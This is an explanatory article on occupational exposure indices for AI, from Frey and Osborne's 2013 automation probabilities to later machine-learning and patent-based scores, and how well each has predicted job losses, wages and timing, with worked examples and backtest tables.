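# How Measures of Occupational Exposure to AI Change as AI Advances, and How Well They Have Predicted Job Loss

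## What an exposure score measures and where time enters it

An occupational exposure index scores each occupation by how much of its work a technology could do or greatly speed up. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published the best-known early index in 2013. Many others have followed, and most of the recent ones are about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) reports that the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum all rely on exposure frameworks to describe which workers AI may affect.

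Each index is based on the AI of a particular date, called its vintage. AI keeps improving after that date, but the index is usually not updated. Mouchel and colleagues note that economists were still using scores from 2023 in employment studies in 2026, partly because the original scoring exercise was not designed to be repeated.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Nearly all of these indices rest on the task-based approach, which treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks that a machine may or may not be able to do. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) described work from a "machine's-eye" view, as a series of tasks such as moving an object, performing a calculation or passing on information. *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) distinguishes a task, which is an activity that produces output, from a skill,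 which is something the worker has.

Researchers measure exposure by task because a machine seldom takes over a whole occupation. It might take over a clerk's filing, for example, while the clerk keeps the same job title and does other work. Autor and colleagues found many such changes in American data from the computer age. Their model attributed much of the growing demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998 to changes in tasks, and almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations, which a count of job titles alone would have missed.

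They also had to decide which tasks a computer could do. They counted any task for which a programmer could write explicit steps, and they called these tasks routine. Their examples of nonroutine tasks included driving a car through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal cheque, which were sensible choices in 2003 but would not be on such a list today.

Most researchers take their task descriptions from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It describes about 900 occupations, and the version that Mouchel and colleagues used has 18,796 tasks for 923 occupations, or about twenty each. O*NET's data come from sources that include people who do the job, occupational experts, analysts and employers' job postings, according to its *Data Collection Overview*. Workers rate each task for importance, relevance and frequency. The *Task Statements* file defines a task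 as core if its relevance is at least 67% and its average importance is at least 3 out of 5. The rest are supplemental. The database does not record how many hours workers spend on each task.

### The formula, and a small example

To get from tasks to an occupation, an index takes each task's share of working time, multiplies it by the task's score, and adds up the results:

exposure of an occupation = sum over its tasks of (time share × task score)

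A score of 1 means the technology could do the task or greatly speed it up, and 0 means it could do neither. Many indices also allow 0.5. Under the 2023 language-model rubric (the written rule for rating tasks), a task scores 0.5 if it needs extra software around the AI.

Suppose an office job has three tasks. Drafting letters and minutes takes 50% of the worker's week and scores 1 because a language model does it well. A monthly report that draws on the firm's internal systems takes another 30% and scores 0.5. Receiving visitors and carrying the post around takes the last 20% and scores 0. Weighting each score by its share of time gives the job an exposure of 0.50 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.65. If a newer model can work inside the firm's systems unaided, the report's score rises to 1 and the job's exposure rises to 0.80. The post still scores 0 because a better language model still can't carry it.

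| Situation | Drafting | Monthly report | Visitors and post | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 50% × 1 | 30% × 0.5 | 20% × 0 | 0.65 |
| Newer model | 50% × 1 | 30% × 1 | 20% × 0 | 0.80 |
| Newer model, after the worker's hours have shifted | 25% × 1 | 30% × 1 | 45% × 0 | 0.55 |

(The last row comes up again below.)

The score of 0.65 means that AI could do or speed up tasks that fill about two thirds of the working week, counting harder tasks for less. It does not mean that 65% of such jobs will disappear, or that each has a 65% chance of disappearing.

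Even that depends on knowing how long the tasks take, and index builders have mostly had to improvise. Some weight tasks by importance and others by frequency, while scores from the 2023 rubric give core tasks a weight of 1 and supplemental tasks 0.5. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates hours by combining the frequency ratings with a language model's judgements about which of two tasks takes longer, and requires the hours to add up to a normal working day. Under the core-and-supplemental weights, 44% of massage therapists' tasks count as exposed (writing treatment plans, keeping records, referring clients elsewhere). By the new estimate, those tasks fill 16% of their working time, presumably because massage takes up most of the rest. Across all occupations, time weights lowered exposure for most but raised it for the most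 exposed, and replaced 11 of the top 25. The estimated hours are partly a language model's guess, so the new ranking isn't definitive either, but a ranking that changes this much with the weights is a fragile basis for policy.

### Four things that move

The most obvious change over time is in what machines can do, which enters through the task scores. Capabilities improve unevenly, as in the example, where one task's score jumped and another's stayed at zero. Scores also can't exceed 1, so once drafting reaches 1, no later model can raise it, even if the first model only helped with the letters and the later one writes and sends them all by itself. An index can therefore stop rising while the technology is still advancing fast.

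The plain formula has no term for cost. In the economic theory behind the task approach, summarised in *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a firm compares the cost of doing each task with a worker and with a machine and picks the cheaper. Suppose the monthly report takes $300 of a worker's time. If an AI system can produce it for $400, including the time someone spends checking it, the task is exposed but the firm keeps using the worker. When the price drops to $200, the firm switches to the AI system, but the exposure score stays the same. Autor and colleagues built their model on this mechanism, with the falling price of computing power driving everything else in it.

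Adoption, the actual use of a technology at work, lags behind both. Firms have to buy the technology, connect it to their systems, train people and sometimes wait for the law to allow it. If the office job has an exposure of 0.65 and AI handles a fifth of the exposed hours, its exposure weighted by use is 0.13.

The job itself also changes. The August 2026 release of O*NET updated 218 occupations and added or revised "emerging tasks" for 49 of them, according to the database's *What's New?* page. An earlier release, listed in its *Content Updates Since Release 4.0*, identified new tasks involving drones for 55 occupations. AI can also change the tasks itself, which can lower an occupation's exposure score. Suppose that in a 40-hour week the newer model halves the office worker's 20 hours of drafting, and the manager fills the spare 10 hours with visitors and post. The time shares are now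 25%, 30% and 45%, and exposure has fallen from 0.80 to 0.55. The occupation looks safer, although the model is no less capable, because the model has already taken over part of the work.

An index computed only once uses one release of the task list and AI capabilities as of one date, and it leaves out cost and adoption. It therefore doesn't reflect later changes in any of the four. A reader who infers changes in employment directly from the score is in effect assuming that AI is free and that everyone already uses it.

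### Exposure, adoption and displacement

Displacement is the loss of jobs, hours or hiring in an occupation because a technology does the work. It is distinct from exposure and adoption, and any of the three can occur without the others. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a research brief from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, gives the example of typewriter mechanics. No one ever built a robot to repair typewriters, so the mechanics' tasks would still have scored low for automation when offices stopped using typewriters and the mechanics lost their work.

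The opposite case, high exposure with steady or rising employment, is more important for judging indices. Cash machines took over bank tellers' most common tasks, handing out cash and taking deposits. *Toil and Technology* (Bessen 2015) reports that the number of tellers in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. That made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of urban branches grew by 43%. Together, these changes left urban banks with about 93% of the tellers they began with. The remaining tellers spent less time counting cash and more time with customers, especially small businesses, whose needs a machine could not meet.

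Weaving is a more extreme example. Power looms automated 98% of the labour in a yard of cloth in the 19th century, yet Bessen points out that factory weaving jobs grew. With 2% of the labour left per yard, output had to grow fifty-fold just to keep the same number of weavers busy. Jobs grew because cloth became cheap enough that people bought far more of it. Demand for monthly reports may not grow as much.

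Automation also does not always turn out well for workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, split its effect on the demand for labour into three parts. Demand falls when machines take over tasks (the displacement effect) and rises in the remaining tasks when production becomes cheaper (the productivity effect). New tasks for people also raise demand, and Acemoglu and Restrepo cite an estimate that about half of US employment growth from 1980 to 2015 was in occupations whose titles or tasks had changed. The bad case for workers is a machine only slightly better than cheap labour, because it displaces as many people as a much better machine would but barely lowers costs. An exposure score covers at most the displacement effect, so demand for labour can rise in one occupation and fall in another with the same score, depending on how far the machine cuts costs and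 how much more customers then buy.

### Three tests

Most people who build these indices say they are not predicting job loss. Mouchel and colleagues write, "Exposure is not displacement, realized adoption, or a forecast of wages." The ILO brief says that nobody should use the scores to forecast job losses. *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, a commentary from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a US think tank, calls the scores conjecture rather than measurement.

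People read exposure scores as predictions of job loss anyway. Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of US employment was in occupations at high risk of automation, and by 2015 Bessen was already explaining that this did not mean nearly half of all jobs were about to disappear. The index builders are partly to blame, because they don't agree on what exposure means. The ILO found that some treat it as a risk of automation, others as a chance for AI to assist workers, and others as potential for any kind of change.

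An index can still be tested despite these disclaimers. The ILO recommends the scores as early warning indicators, so they have to identify the right occupations, and do so early. A backtest checks this by comparing an index with what happened after its vintage. It can test ranking, size and timing, and an index may do well on one and badly on another.

The least demanding test of an exposure score is whether it ranks occupations correctly, so that those with high scores later lost more jobs, hours or pay than those with low scores. Even this is hard to establish, because interest rates and many other factors also affect occupations unequally. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth warns that most studies linking exposure to employment cannot separate the effect of AI from these other factors.

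An exposure score alone cannot predict how many jobs an occupation will lose, because it includes no rate for converting exposure into job losses. Suppose three occupations score 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, and their employment then falls by 4%, 2% and 0%. The scores rank the losses correctly, but a reader who took 0.8 to mean that 80% of the jobs would disappear would be misreading the score and overestimating the loss by a factor of twenty. Someone has to supply a conversion rate before the scores can produce a testable forecast of the size of job losses.

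The example of bank tellers is most instructive about timing. The number of tellers in the United States stayed roughly level from 1980 to 2010, according to an opinion piece in *Vanguard Chief Economist* by an economist at the investment firm Vanguard (Schickling, 2026). Then mobile banking made most branch visits unnecessary, and the number fell. A 2000 law giving electronic signatures the same legal force as ink ones had helped make this possible. The share of customers who mainly used branches went from 36% in 2007 to 9% in 2025. By this dating, the decline in tellers had already begun when Bessen cited them as an occupation that had survived automation.

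An index from 1980 that ranked tellers near the top would thus have looked wrong for thirty years before it looked right. Its eventual success would have been partly luck, since the smartphones that caused the job losses did not exist when it was made. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now projects that teller employment will fall by another 13%, or 44,700 jobs, between 2025 and 2035.

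## 2013 to 2019: Frey and Osborne's probabilities and how they turned out

For about ten years after 2003, most economists who studied computers and jobs shared the view of Autor, Levy and Murnane that computers replace people in routine tasks, both cognitive ones such as bookkeeping and manual ones such as repetitive assembly. In this view, computers also make people in nonroutine cognitive work more productive. This fitted the American record well, since middle-income routine jobs had been shrinking while well-paid cognitive jobs and low-paid service jobs grew.

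Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, argued that the theory would not hold for much longer. Driving in traffic had been on the nonroutine list, yet in 2010 Google announced that it had several self-driving Toyota Priuses. Engineers had got there with sensors, detailed maps and a great deal of data, and Frey and Osborne expected the same approach to work for most other tasks. They made an exception for tasks that ran into one of three "engineering bottlenecks":

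- **Perception and manipulation.** Robots coped badly with cluttered places such as homes, with irregular objects, and with their own mistakes, such as dropping something.
- **Creative intelligence.** Computers could produce novelty, but nobody could state clearly enough what makes a new idea good.
- **Social intelligence.** Computers could not read people's emotions well enough to persuade, negotiate or care for someone.

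Frey and Osborne thought that jobs with a lot of such work would be safe for the next decade or two.

### Seventy labels and a classifier

Frey and Osborne wanted a score for each of 702 occupations but were confident about only some of them, so they began with 70. They worked with a group of machine-learning researchers and drew on a workshop at Oxford University. They read each occupation's tasks in O*NET and asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do the job, given enough data. An occupation got a 1 if they thought a machine could do all of its tasks and a 0 otherwise. Cashiers, accountants and loan officers got a 1, while doctors, lawyers and waiters got a 0. Under this rule, a secretary would get a 0 if a machine could write the letters but not receive the visitors.

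Next they described every occupation with nine O*NET variables, chosen to represent the bottlenecks. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represented perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts represented creative intelligence. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others represented social intelligence. Most of the variables measure the level of ability a job needs. For example, screwing in a light bulb needs a low level of manual dexterity, packing oranges into crates at speed needs a medium level, and open-heart surgery needs a high level.

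A statistical method called a Gaussian process classifier then linked the nine numbers to the labels. Roughly, it treats each occupation as a point in a space with nine dimensions and assumes that points close together have similar scores. An unlabelled occupation whose numbers resemble a cashier's gets a high score, and one that resembles a doctor gets a low one. An occupation far from all the labelled ones ends up near 0.5, because the classifier has nothing to go on. The underlying score, f, can be any number, and a standard formula turns it into a probability:

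probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An f of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, an f of −3 gives 0.047 (the published figure for mathematicians), and an f of 4.6 gives 0.99 (the figure for telemarketers).

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier on 100 random splits of the labelled occupations, each time training it on one half and having it predict the labels of the other. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it ranked the one labelled 1 higher about 89% of the time. The figure was 83% for a simpler method that gives each variable a fixed weight, and would be 50% for guessing.

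That is a good result, but it only means that the nine variables reproduce the labellers' opinions. If the labellers were wrong about accountants, the classifier would also be wrong about occupations that resemble accountancy. In *Behind the headline number* (2019), Coelli and Borland, two economists at the University of Melbourne, identify the subjective labels as a major problem.

Frey and Osborne knew that some labels might be wrong and let the classifier's scores override them. Waiters were labelled 0 but scored 0.94, and surveyors were labelled 1 but scored 0.38. It's hard to see the waiters' score as a correction. Some near-identical jobs also got very different scores. Barbers scored 0.80 and hairdressers 0.11, while tour guides scored 0.91 and travel guides 0.057. The nine variables leave out a lot, including whether customers want a person to do the job. Fashion models scored 0.98,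 presumably because the job needs little dexterity, originality or negotiation.

### 47%, in perhaps a decade or two

Frey and Osborne called an occupation high risk if its probability was at least 0.7, and low risk if it was below 0.3. High-risk occupations had 47% of US employment in 2010, or roughly 65 million jobs. Another 19% was at medium risk and 33% at low risk. The 47% depends on the cut-off, because it includes every job in an occupation at or above 0.7 and none in occupations below it. Maids and housekeepers, at 0.69, were therefore left out.

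Frey and Osborne's 0.94 for accountants is the estimated chance that machines could do the whole occupation, whereas an exposure score is the share of its tasks that they could do. Like most later index builders, Frey and Osborne did not try to estimate how many jobs automation would eliminate. Their estimates left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance.

Frey and Osborne wrote that the high-risk jobs could be automated over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", that is, by some time between 2023 and 2033. They proposed reading the probabilities as a rough timeline. They expected a first wave of automation to affect transport (truck drivers scored 0.79), office support and factory production, along with many sales, service and construction jobs. Progress would then slow while engineers worked on perception and manipulation. A second wave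 would come only once computers had creative and social intelligence.

Frey and Osborne's forecast was slightly confused. The people labelling occupations had to consider the best equipment of 2013, but the forecast was for 2023 or 2033. The text and the scores also disagree in places. Frey and Osborne wrote that even the work of software engineers "may soon largely be computerisable", yet they gave application developers a probability of 0.042.

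The index also gave each occupation a single probability that covered both software and mobile robots. A paralegal's 0.94 depends on programs that search legal documents, while a dishwasher's 0.77 depends on a machine that can handle plates. Anyone who later wanted to update the paralegal's score for better software without changing the dishwasher's had to label the occupations again.

### Why another method gave 9%

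Other researchers applied the American probabilities to other countries and estimated that 35% of jobs in Finland and 59% in Germany were at high risk of automation. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people with the same job title do different tasks. Bookkeeping clerks had a 98% probability of automation, but only 24% of them had jobs that involved neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople had a 92% probability, but only 4% had such jobs.

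Arntz and colleagues therefore scored individual workers, using PIAAC, an international survey of adult skills in which people report what they do at work. They matched Frey and Osborne's probabilities to the American respondents. Because the survey's occupation groups were broad, each person started with several possible probabilities, and the researchers repeatedly gave more weight to those that best fitted the person's tasks. They then used a regression to estimate how the probability varied with tasks, education and other characteristics. Workers who spent more time influencing others or cooperating with colleagues had lower estimated probabilities, while those who spent more time selling, exchanging information or using their hands had higher ones.

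Only 9% of American workers were still in jobs with a 70% or higher probability of automation. The average across 21 countries was also 9%. The share was 6% in Korea and 12% in Germany, where the older method had given 59%.

Most of the gap comes from Frey and Osborne's assumption that everyone in an occupation does the same tasks. In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Risk of Automation*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2017) let tasks vary within occupations and held everything else equal. The share of American jobs at high risk fell from 38% to 9%. The 38% comes from applying Frey and Osborne's approach to Arntz and colleagues' own data, so the remaining nine points, from 47% down to 38%, presumably reflect the different survey and its broader occupation groups.

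Arntz and colleagues derived their 9% from Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so it depends on the same 2013 judgements about what machines can do. If those judgements were too pessimistic or too optimistic, both the 9% and Frey and Osborne's own estimate are off.

The regression may also have lowered the figure by itself, because it predicts averages, which vary less than the numbers that go into them. Suppose two workers report the same tasks, but one starts with a probability of 0.98 and the other with 0.40. The regression gives both of them 0.69, so the first worker leaves the high-risk group even though neither worker's tasks have changed. Arntz and colleagues found that their method moved people away from both extremes. Some of that is real variation between workers, and some could be due to this averaging.

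Face-to-face contact also does not always protect a job. Frey and Osborne pointed out that self-service tills had largely replaced cashiers' work, even though cashiers deal with customers in person. Shoppers were willing to scan their own groceries, so the machines did not need to converse with them. Arntz and colleagues are right that 47% overstates how many jobs machines could do in full, but 9% probably understates how many were vulnerable, since a firm can sometimes drop the task that is hard to automate.

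### Did the right occupations shrink?

Broadly yes, but the relationship is weak. ITIF's *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022) compared the probabilities with changes in US employment from 2013 to 2021. ITIF is a think tank that argues against alarm about automation, but it still found that occupations with higher probabilities did slightly worse. The correlation was 0.26, which means that the probabilities account for about 7% of the variation in job growth. Insurance underwriters, at 0.99, grew by 16.4%. Recreational therapists, the safest occupation on the whole list, shrank by 8.9%. (ITIF calls underwriters the riskiest occupation, but four others rank above them, with telemarketers at the top.)

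In *Behind those headlines* (2019), Coelli and Borland tested the probabilities against US employment from 2013 to 2018 and reached a harsher verdict, calling the predictions "anything but accurate". That is fair to the newspaper version, in which nearly half of all jobs disappear, but less fair to Frey and Osborne, whose predictions covered ten or twenty years.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, ran a similar check on its own measure of risk. That measure accounts for differences in workers' tasks and put 14% of jobs at high risk across countries and 10% in the United States, according to Hyee. In *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation*, Georgieff and Milanez (2021) followed 38 occupations in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by 6% in high-risk jobs and by 18% in low-risk jobs. This supports the general idea of ranking occupations by automation risk but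 does not test Frey and Osborne's list.

In a more recent test from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, *Rethinking Automation Risk*, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) compared employment and wages in 2019 and 2024. They selected the 40 occupations with the highest AI applicability scores and the 40 with the lowest, using a newer measure that Microsoft researchers had calculated from 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot assistant in 2024. They found Frey and Osborne probabilities for 70 of the 80 occupations. The medians in this table come from their lists of individual occupations.

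| Risk group in 2013 | Occupations | Number that shrank | Average change in jobs | Median change in jobs | Average change in wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.7 or more) | 36 | 21 | −3% | −3.5% | +26% |
| Moderate | 18 | 11 | −6% | −7.5% | +21% |
| Low (below 0.3) | 16 | 8 | +8% | +0.5% | +22% |

Low-risk occupations did best, as the probabilities would suggest, but high-risk occupations did no worse than moderate-risk ones. The averages also weight all occupations equally, regardless of size, and a few outliers move them a lot. The number of people working as models rose by 131%, and without that occupation the high-risk average drops to about −6%, level with the moderate group. Among low-risk occupations, employment of prosthodontists (dentists who fit false teeth) grew by 55%. The medians, which are less sensitive to outliers, differ by only four percentage points between the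 high- and low-risk groups.

The sample is also an odd choice for judging Frey and Osborne's probabilities, because it contains only the extremes of Microsoft's ranking. It leaves out cashiers, retail salespeople and general office clerks, occupations that all scored above 0.9 in 2013. The pandemic also fell in the middle of the period.

Broady and colleagues made the same comparison for the AI applicability score. Employment in the highest-scoring occupations rose by about 4%, to 8.6 million, and wages rose by 22%. In the lowest-scoring occupations, employment fell by about 1% and wages rose by 25%. These figures can't test how well the score predicts job loss, because the scores describe how people used Copilot in 2024 and most of the employment changes came earlier. ChatGPT was only released in November 2022. At most, the comparison shows that the occupations where AI proved most useful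 had not been in general decline beforehand.

The modest success of the 2013 ranking may have little to do with Frey and Osborne's view of machine learning. They gave much lower probabilities to well-paid and highly educated occupations, which can grow for reasons unrelated to computers. Some of their best predictions also followed an old trend. For example, they listed telephone operators among the workers whom computers had been replacing for decades, and the 2003 theory of routine tasks would have led to the same prediction without a classifier.

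### How many jobs, and when?

As a forecast of job losses, 47% was far too high. If the high-risk occupations had disappeared at a steady pace over twenty years, they would have lost a quarter of their original jobs in any five-year period. In the Chicago sample, they lost an average of 3%. The forecast did fit a few occupations, since seven of the 36 lost a quarter or more of their jobs, including telemarketers (51%), switchboard operators (47%) and proofreaders (33%).

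Other evidence supports this. Michael Handel of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics studied occupations that people often describe as threatened and found "little evidence of dramatic trends". His figures ran from 1999 to just before the pandemic, with projections to 2029, according to *Technology and Job Categories in Decline* (2022), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist. Georgieff and Milanez found that total employment grew in all 21 countries they studied, and grew no more slowly in countries with more jobs at risk. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, the widespread job losses that people had feared from the AI of the 2010s had still not happened by September 2025.

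Wages did not follow the probabilities either, rising most in the high-risk group. The gap nearly closes if the occupation "models", whose pay rose by 124%, is excluded. Broady and colleagues suggest that employers may have had to pay more to fill unpleasant jobs, or that the workers who remained were more experienced.

Timing is harder to judge because the longer version of Frey and Osborne's horizon runs until 2033. Broady and colleagues date the probabilities to 2017, when Frey and Osborne published them in a journal, but the numbers are from 2013. Their data therefore cover roughly the sixth to the eleventh year, late enough for a first wave of automation to be visible if it was going to take only a decade. It is visible in telephone and clerical work, but much less so in physical work. Frey and Osborne described forklifts as "imminently automatable", but employment of drivers of forklifts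 and other industrial trucks grew by 28% between 2019 and 2024. Employment of roofers, whose probability of automation was put at 0.90, grew by 5%.

Frey and Osborne's bigger mistake was the order of the two waves. They expected work requiring creative and social intelligence to be automated last, and gave subtle jokes as an example of something computers would struggle to produce. Broady and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people rated ChatGPT's jokes as at least as funny as those written by humans. They also cite a 2025 study in which language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for people. Software could write before robots had replaced roofers or dishwashers, so newer indices rank many well-paid desk jobs as the most exposed.

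The index's probability of 0.038 for writers and authors thus badly underestimated the technology, but large job losses had not followed by 2024. Employment of writers and authors rose by 4% between 2019 and 2024, while employment of editors, whose probability was 0.055, fell by 1%.

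## 2018 to 2021: machine-learning indices and the first tests of their predictions

The best-known indices of the next few years were narrower than Frey and Osborne's. They scored occupations for exposure to machine learning, in which a computer learns a task from examples instead of following steps that a programmer wrote, and they either left robots out or scored them separately. Their builders also went beyond the opinions of a few experts at a workshop, drawing evidence about AI from test results, patents and surveys of online workers. The three approaches produced very different scores for the same jobs.

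### An index that used rates of progress

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Manav Raj and Robert Seamans of New York University developed an index based on measured progress in AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had been collecting AI test results in 16 categories. *Linking Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Skills, Occupations, and Industries* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2017) used the error rates on these tests to calculate a slope for each category, where a steeper slope meant faster progress.

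| AI category | Slope |
|---|---|
| Real-time video games | 0.2710 |
| Image recognition | 0.2300 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.1890 |
| Speech recognition | 0.0810 |
| Language modelling | 0.0127 |
| Translation | 0.0091 |
| Conversation | 0 |
| Writing computer programs | 0 |

They then linked the categories to the 52 abilities that O*NET uses to describe jobs, such as depth perception and written comprehension. For this first draft, the links came from computer science PhD students and the researchers' own judgement. Each occupation's score added up the progress relevant to its abilities:

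impact on an occupation = sum over abilities of (importance × prevalence × progress in the linked AI categories)

An ability linked only to video games therefore counted 21 times as much as one linked equally strongly to language modelling.

*A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2018) was an early attempt to include the trend in AI capabilities in an index of occupational exposure. The published scores covered advances from 2010 to 2015. In principle, anyone could have updated them by adding new AI test results, without rating the jobs again.

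The draft ranked airline pilots, physicists and surgeons highest. Telemarketers, whom Frey and Osborne had given a 99% probability of automation, ranked second from the bottom.

The slopes predicted later progress poorly. Language modelling had one of the lowest slopes five years before ChatGPT's release. Conversation and programming got zeros because the Foundation had little or no data on past progress in either. Slopes from different tests are also hard to compare, since a large improvement at video games may be worth less to an employer than a small one in translation.

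The index's first tests also gave weak results. Felten and colleagues expected the government to rewrite its definitions of the occupations that AI had changed most. Their scores had a correlation of 0.07 with the planned rewrites, which was statistically significant but explained only about half of one percent of the variation. They found no significant correlation with employment changes from 2010 to 2016, and a correlation of −0.17 with wages. A later paper, *The Occupational Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2019), used a revised measure and instead reported a small positive change in wages.

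### The 2021 version drops the trend

The Foundation's project had slowed down after 2017. In the version that most researchers now use, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, left out the slopes. They kept ten applications of AI and gave them equal weight. They asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, how closely each application related to each ability, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding up the ten answers gives each ability an exposure between 0 and 10. An occupation's exposure is then a weighted average:

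exposure = sum of (ability's exposure × prevalence × importance) / sum of (prevalence × importance)

The final step, dividing by the sum of the weights, was new and changed the ranking a great deal. Suppose reasoning has an exposure of 6 and manual dexterity has an exposure of 2. A physicist uses reasoning with a weight of 0.8 and dexterity with a weight of 0.2, while a surgeon uses both with a weight of 0.7. Without the division, the physicist scores 4.8 + 0.4 = 5.2 and the surgeon scores 4.2 + 1.4 = 5.6. Dividing by the sums of their weights, 1.0 and 1.4, leaves the physicist at 5.2 but lowers the surgeon to 4.0, because the surgeon's score was high partly due to using many abilities.

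In the real data, the division moved surgeons from 3rd place to 387th and physicists from 4th to 61st. AI had not become any worse at surgery, but a reader comparing the 2017 and 2021 rankings could easily mistake these drops for a change in the technology.

Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries ranked highest on the index in 2021, and dancers ranked lowest. Felten and colleagues found that the results changed little when they used other sets of applications, because all ten applications relate most closely to cognitive and sensory abilities. This means that the index comes close to measuring how much of a job is mental work. It does not distinguish between AI replacing workers and AI helping them.

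Without the slopes, a score doesn't change as AI advances unless someone revises the applications or repeats the survey. Other researchers have since adapted the abilities method to robots, and *Benchmarking the Future of Work* (Gulati, 2025) added test results back to the method.

### Rating tasks and reading patents

In 2018, Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock published a task-based index called suitability for machine learning. Workers on the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower applied a 23-item rubric to O*NET's descriptions of what people do in each occupation. Machine learning works best when there are many past examples and a clear way to tell a right answer from a wrong one, so it is better suited to sorting insurance claims than to settling a family quarrel.

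*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2022) compares all three indices and describes this one as the most forward-looking. It includes tasks that machine learning might do in the near term, even if no existing system could do them. The other two are closer to measuring what AI could already do.

The economist Michael Webb measured exposure by matching verb-object pairs in AI patents with those in O*NET's descriptions of workers' tasks. For example, if a patent describes a system that classifies images, and a laboratory technician's tasks include classifying images of tissue, the pair "classify, image" appears in both and the task counts as exposed. Occupations with a larger share of such tasks get higher scores.

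Because inventors file new patents every year, researchers can repeat this scoring without a new survey, and they can apply it to any technology that people patent. But a patent does not prove that an invention works well or that anyone will buy it. The matching can also be very broad. RAND's *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Force* (2023), which also compared tasks with patents, found that nearly all US occupations were exposed to AI patents.

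### The same jobs, three different answers

Office and administrative jobs show the disagreement between the indices most clearly. They score high on both the Felten index and suitability for machine learning, but have almost no exposure on Webb's AI score. Sales jobs also score high on suitability for machine learning and low on Webb's score. Professionals score high on the Felten index but low on suitability for machine learning.

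The indices also differ in how exposure relates to pay. Webb's AI score rises strongly with an occupation's pay, while suitability for machine learning has no systematic relationship with it. A government that wanted to help the workers most exposed to AI would therefore help different people depending on which index it used.

Webb's AI score is low for clerks partly because he counted much of their work under a separate score for ordinary software, which is high for office and sales jobs. Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt* suggests that well-paid workers have high AI scores because much of their work involves making predictions. It used Webb's scores to forecast that AI would affect financial managers, programmers, market research specialists and management analysts most.

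The rest comes from differences in what each team scored. An accountant and a tax clerk may need similar abilities but do different tasks. Tasks that look easy for a machine to learn from examples may not appear in any patent.

Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, measured how much a wider set of scores disagreed, including Frey and Osborne's and some older measures of routine work and computer use. On average, one score explained only 11% of the variation in another, and the median was 7%. The closest pair was Webb's AI and software scores, at 49%. Some pairs were negatively correlated. Because the scores measure different things, at most a few of them can predict job loss well in general.

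### Testing the patent method on older technology

Webb could also check his method against technologies whose effects were already visible, which the others could not do. He used patents for industrial robots and for software to score each occupation's exposure to those technologies. The more exposed occupations had lost employment share, and their wages had fallen.

This is good evidence that matching patents to tasks can identify the jobs a technology will affect, but weaker evidence about the AI scores. Robots and software mostly took over tasks, and the AI scores predict job losses only if AI does too. Researchers also remember robots and software because they succeeded, and patents for a technology that never caught on might have matched as many tasks.

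Webb's software score also did less well on a later period. It had no consistent relationship with hiring between 2010 and 2018 when Acemoglu and colleagues added it to their analysis. By then, firms may already have made most of the job cuts that ordinary software allowed. An exposure score can stop being predictive even if the tasks and the technology stay the same.

### Job advertisements, 2010 to 2018

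Acemoglu and colleagues began with a theory of how exposure turns into job losses, which the indices lack. In the simplest case, AI fully replaces workers in the exposed tasks, and the change in a workplace's other jobs is:

change in jobs = exposure × (−1 + (ε × ρ − 1) × π)

ε is how strongly customers respond to a lower price, ρ is how far the firm passes its savings on to them, and π is the percentage saved on each automated task. The −1 is the displacement effect, and the rest of the bracket is the productivity effect. Suppose exposure is 10%, AI saves 30% on each task, the firm passes on all its savings, and a 1% price cut raises sales by 2%. The bracket is then −1 + (2 × 1 − 1) × 0.3 = −0.7, and the workplace loses 7% of its jobs. For jobs to grow, a 1% price cut would have to raise sales by more than 4.3%. Few products have sales that respond this strongly to price, though woven cloth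 in the 19th century may have been one.

They tested the indices on nearly all US online job advertisements from 2010 to 2018. They treated a firm's advertisements in one local area as a workplace, and calculated its exposure from the occupations it was hiring for in 2010 to 2012. They left out the information and business services sectors, which sell AI to others. If the indices work, exposed workplaces should later have advertised for more AI specialists, a sign that they were adopting AI. If AI was replacing people, these workplaces should also have advertised fewer other jobs.

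The table gives the approximate change in job advertisements for a workplace one standard deviation more exposed than another. On the Felten index, one standard deviation is about the gap between finance and mining.

| Index | AI jobs | Other jobs | Other jobs, comparing workplaces of the same firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | +16% | −14% | −5% |
| Webb | +7% | −17% | −2% |
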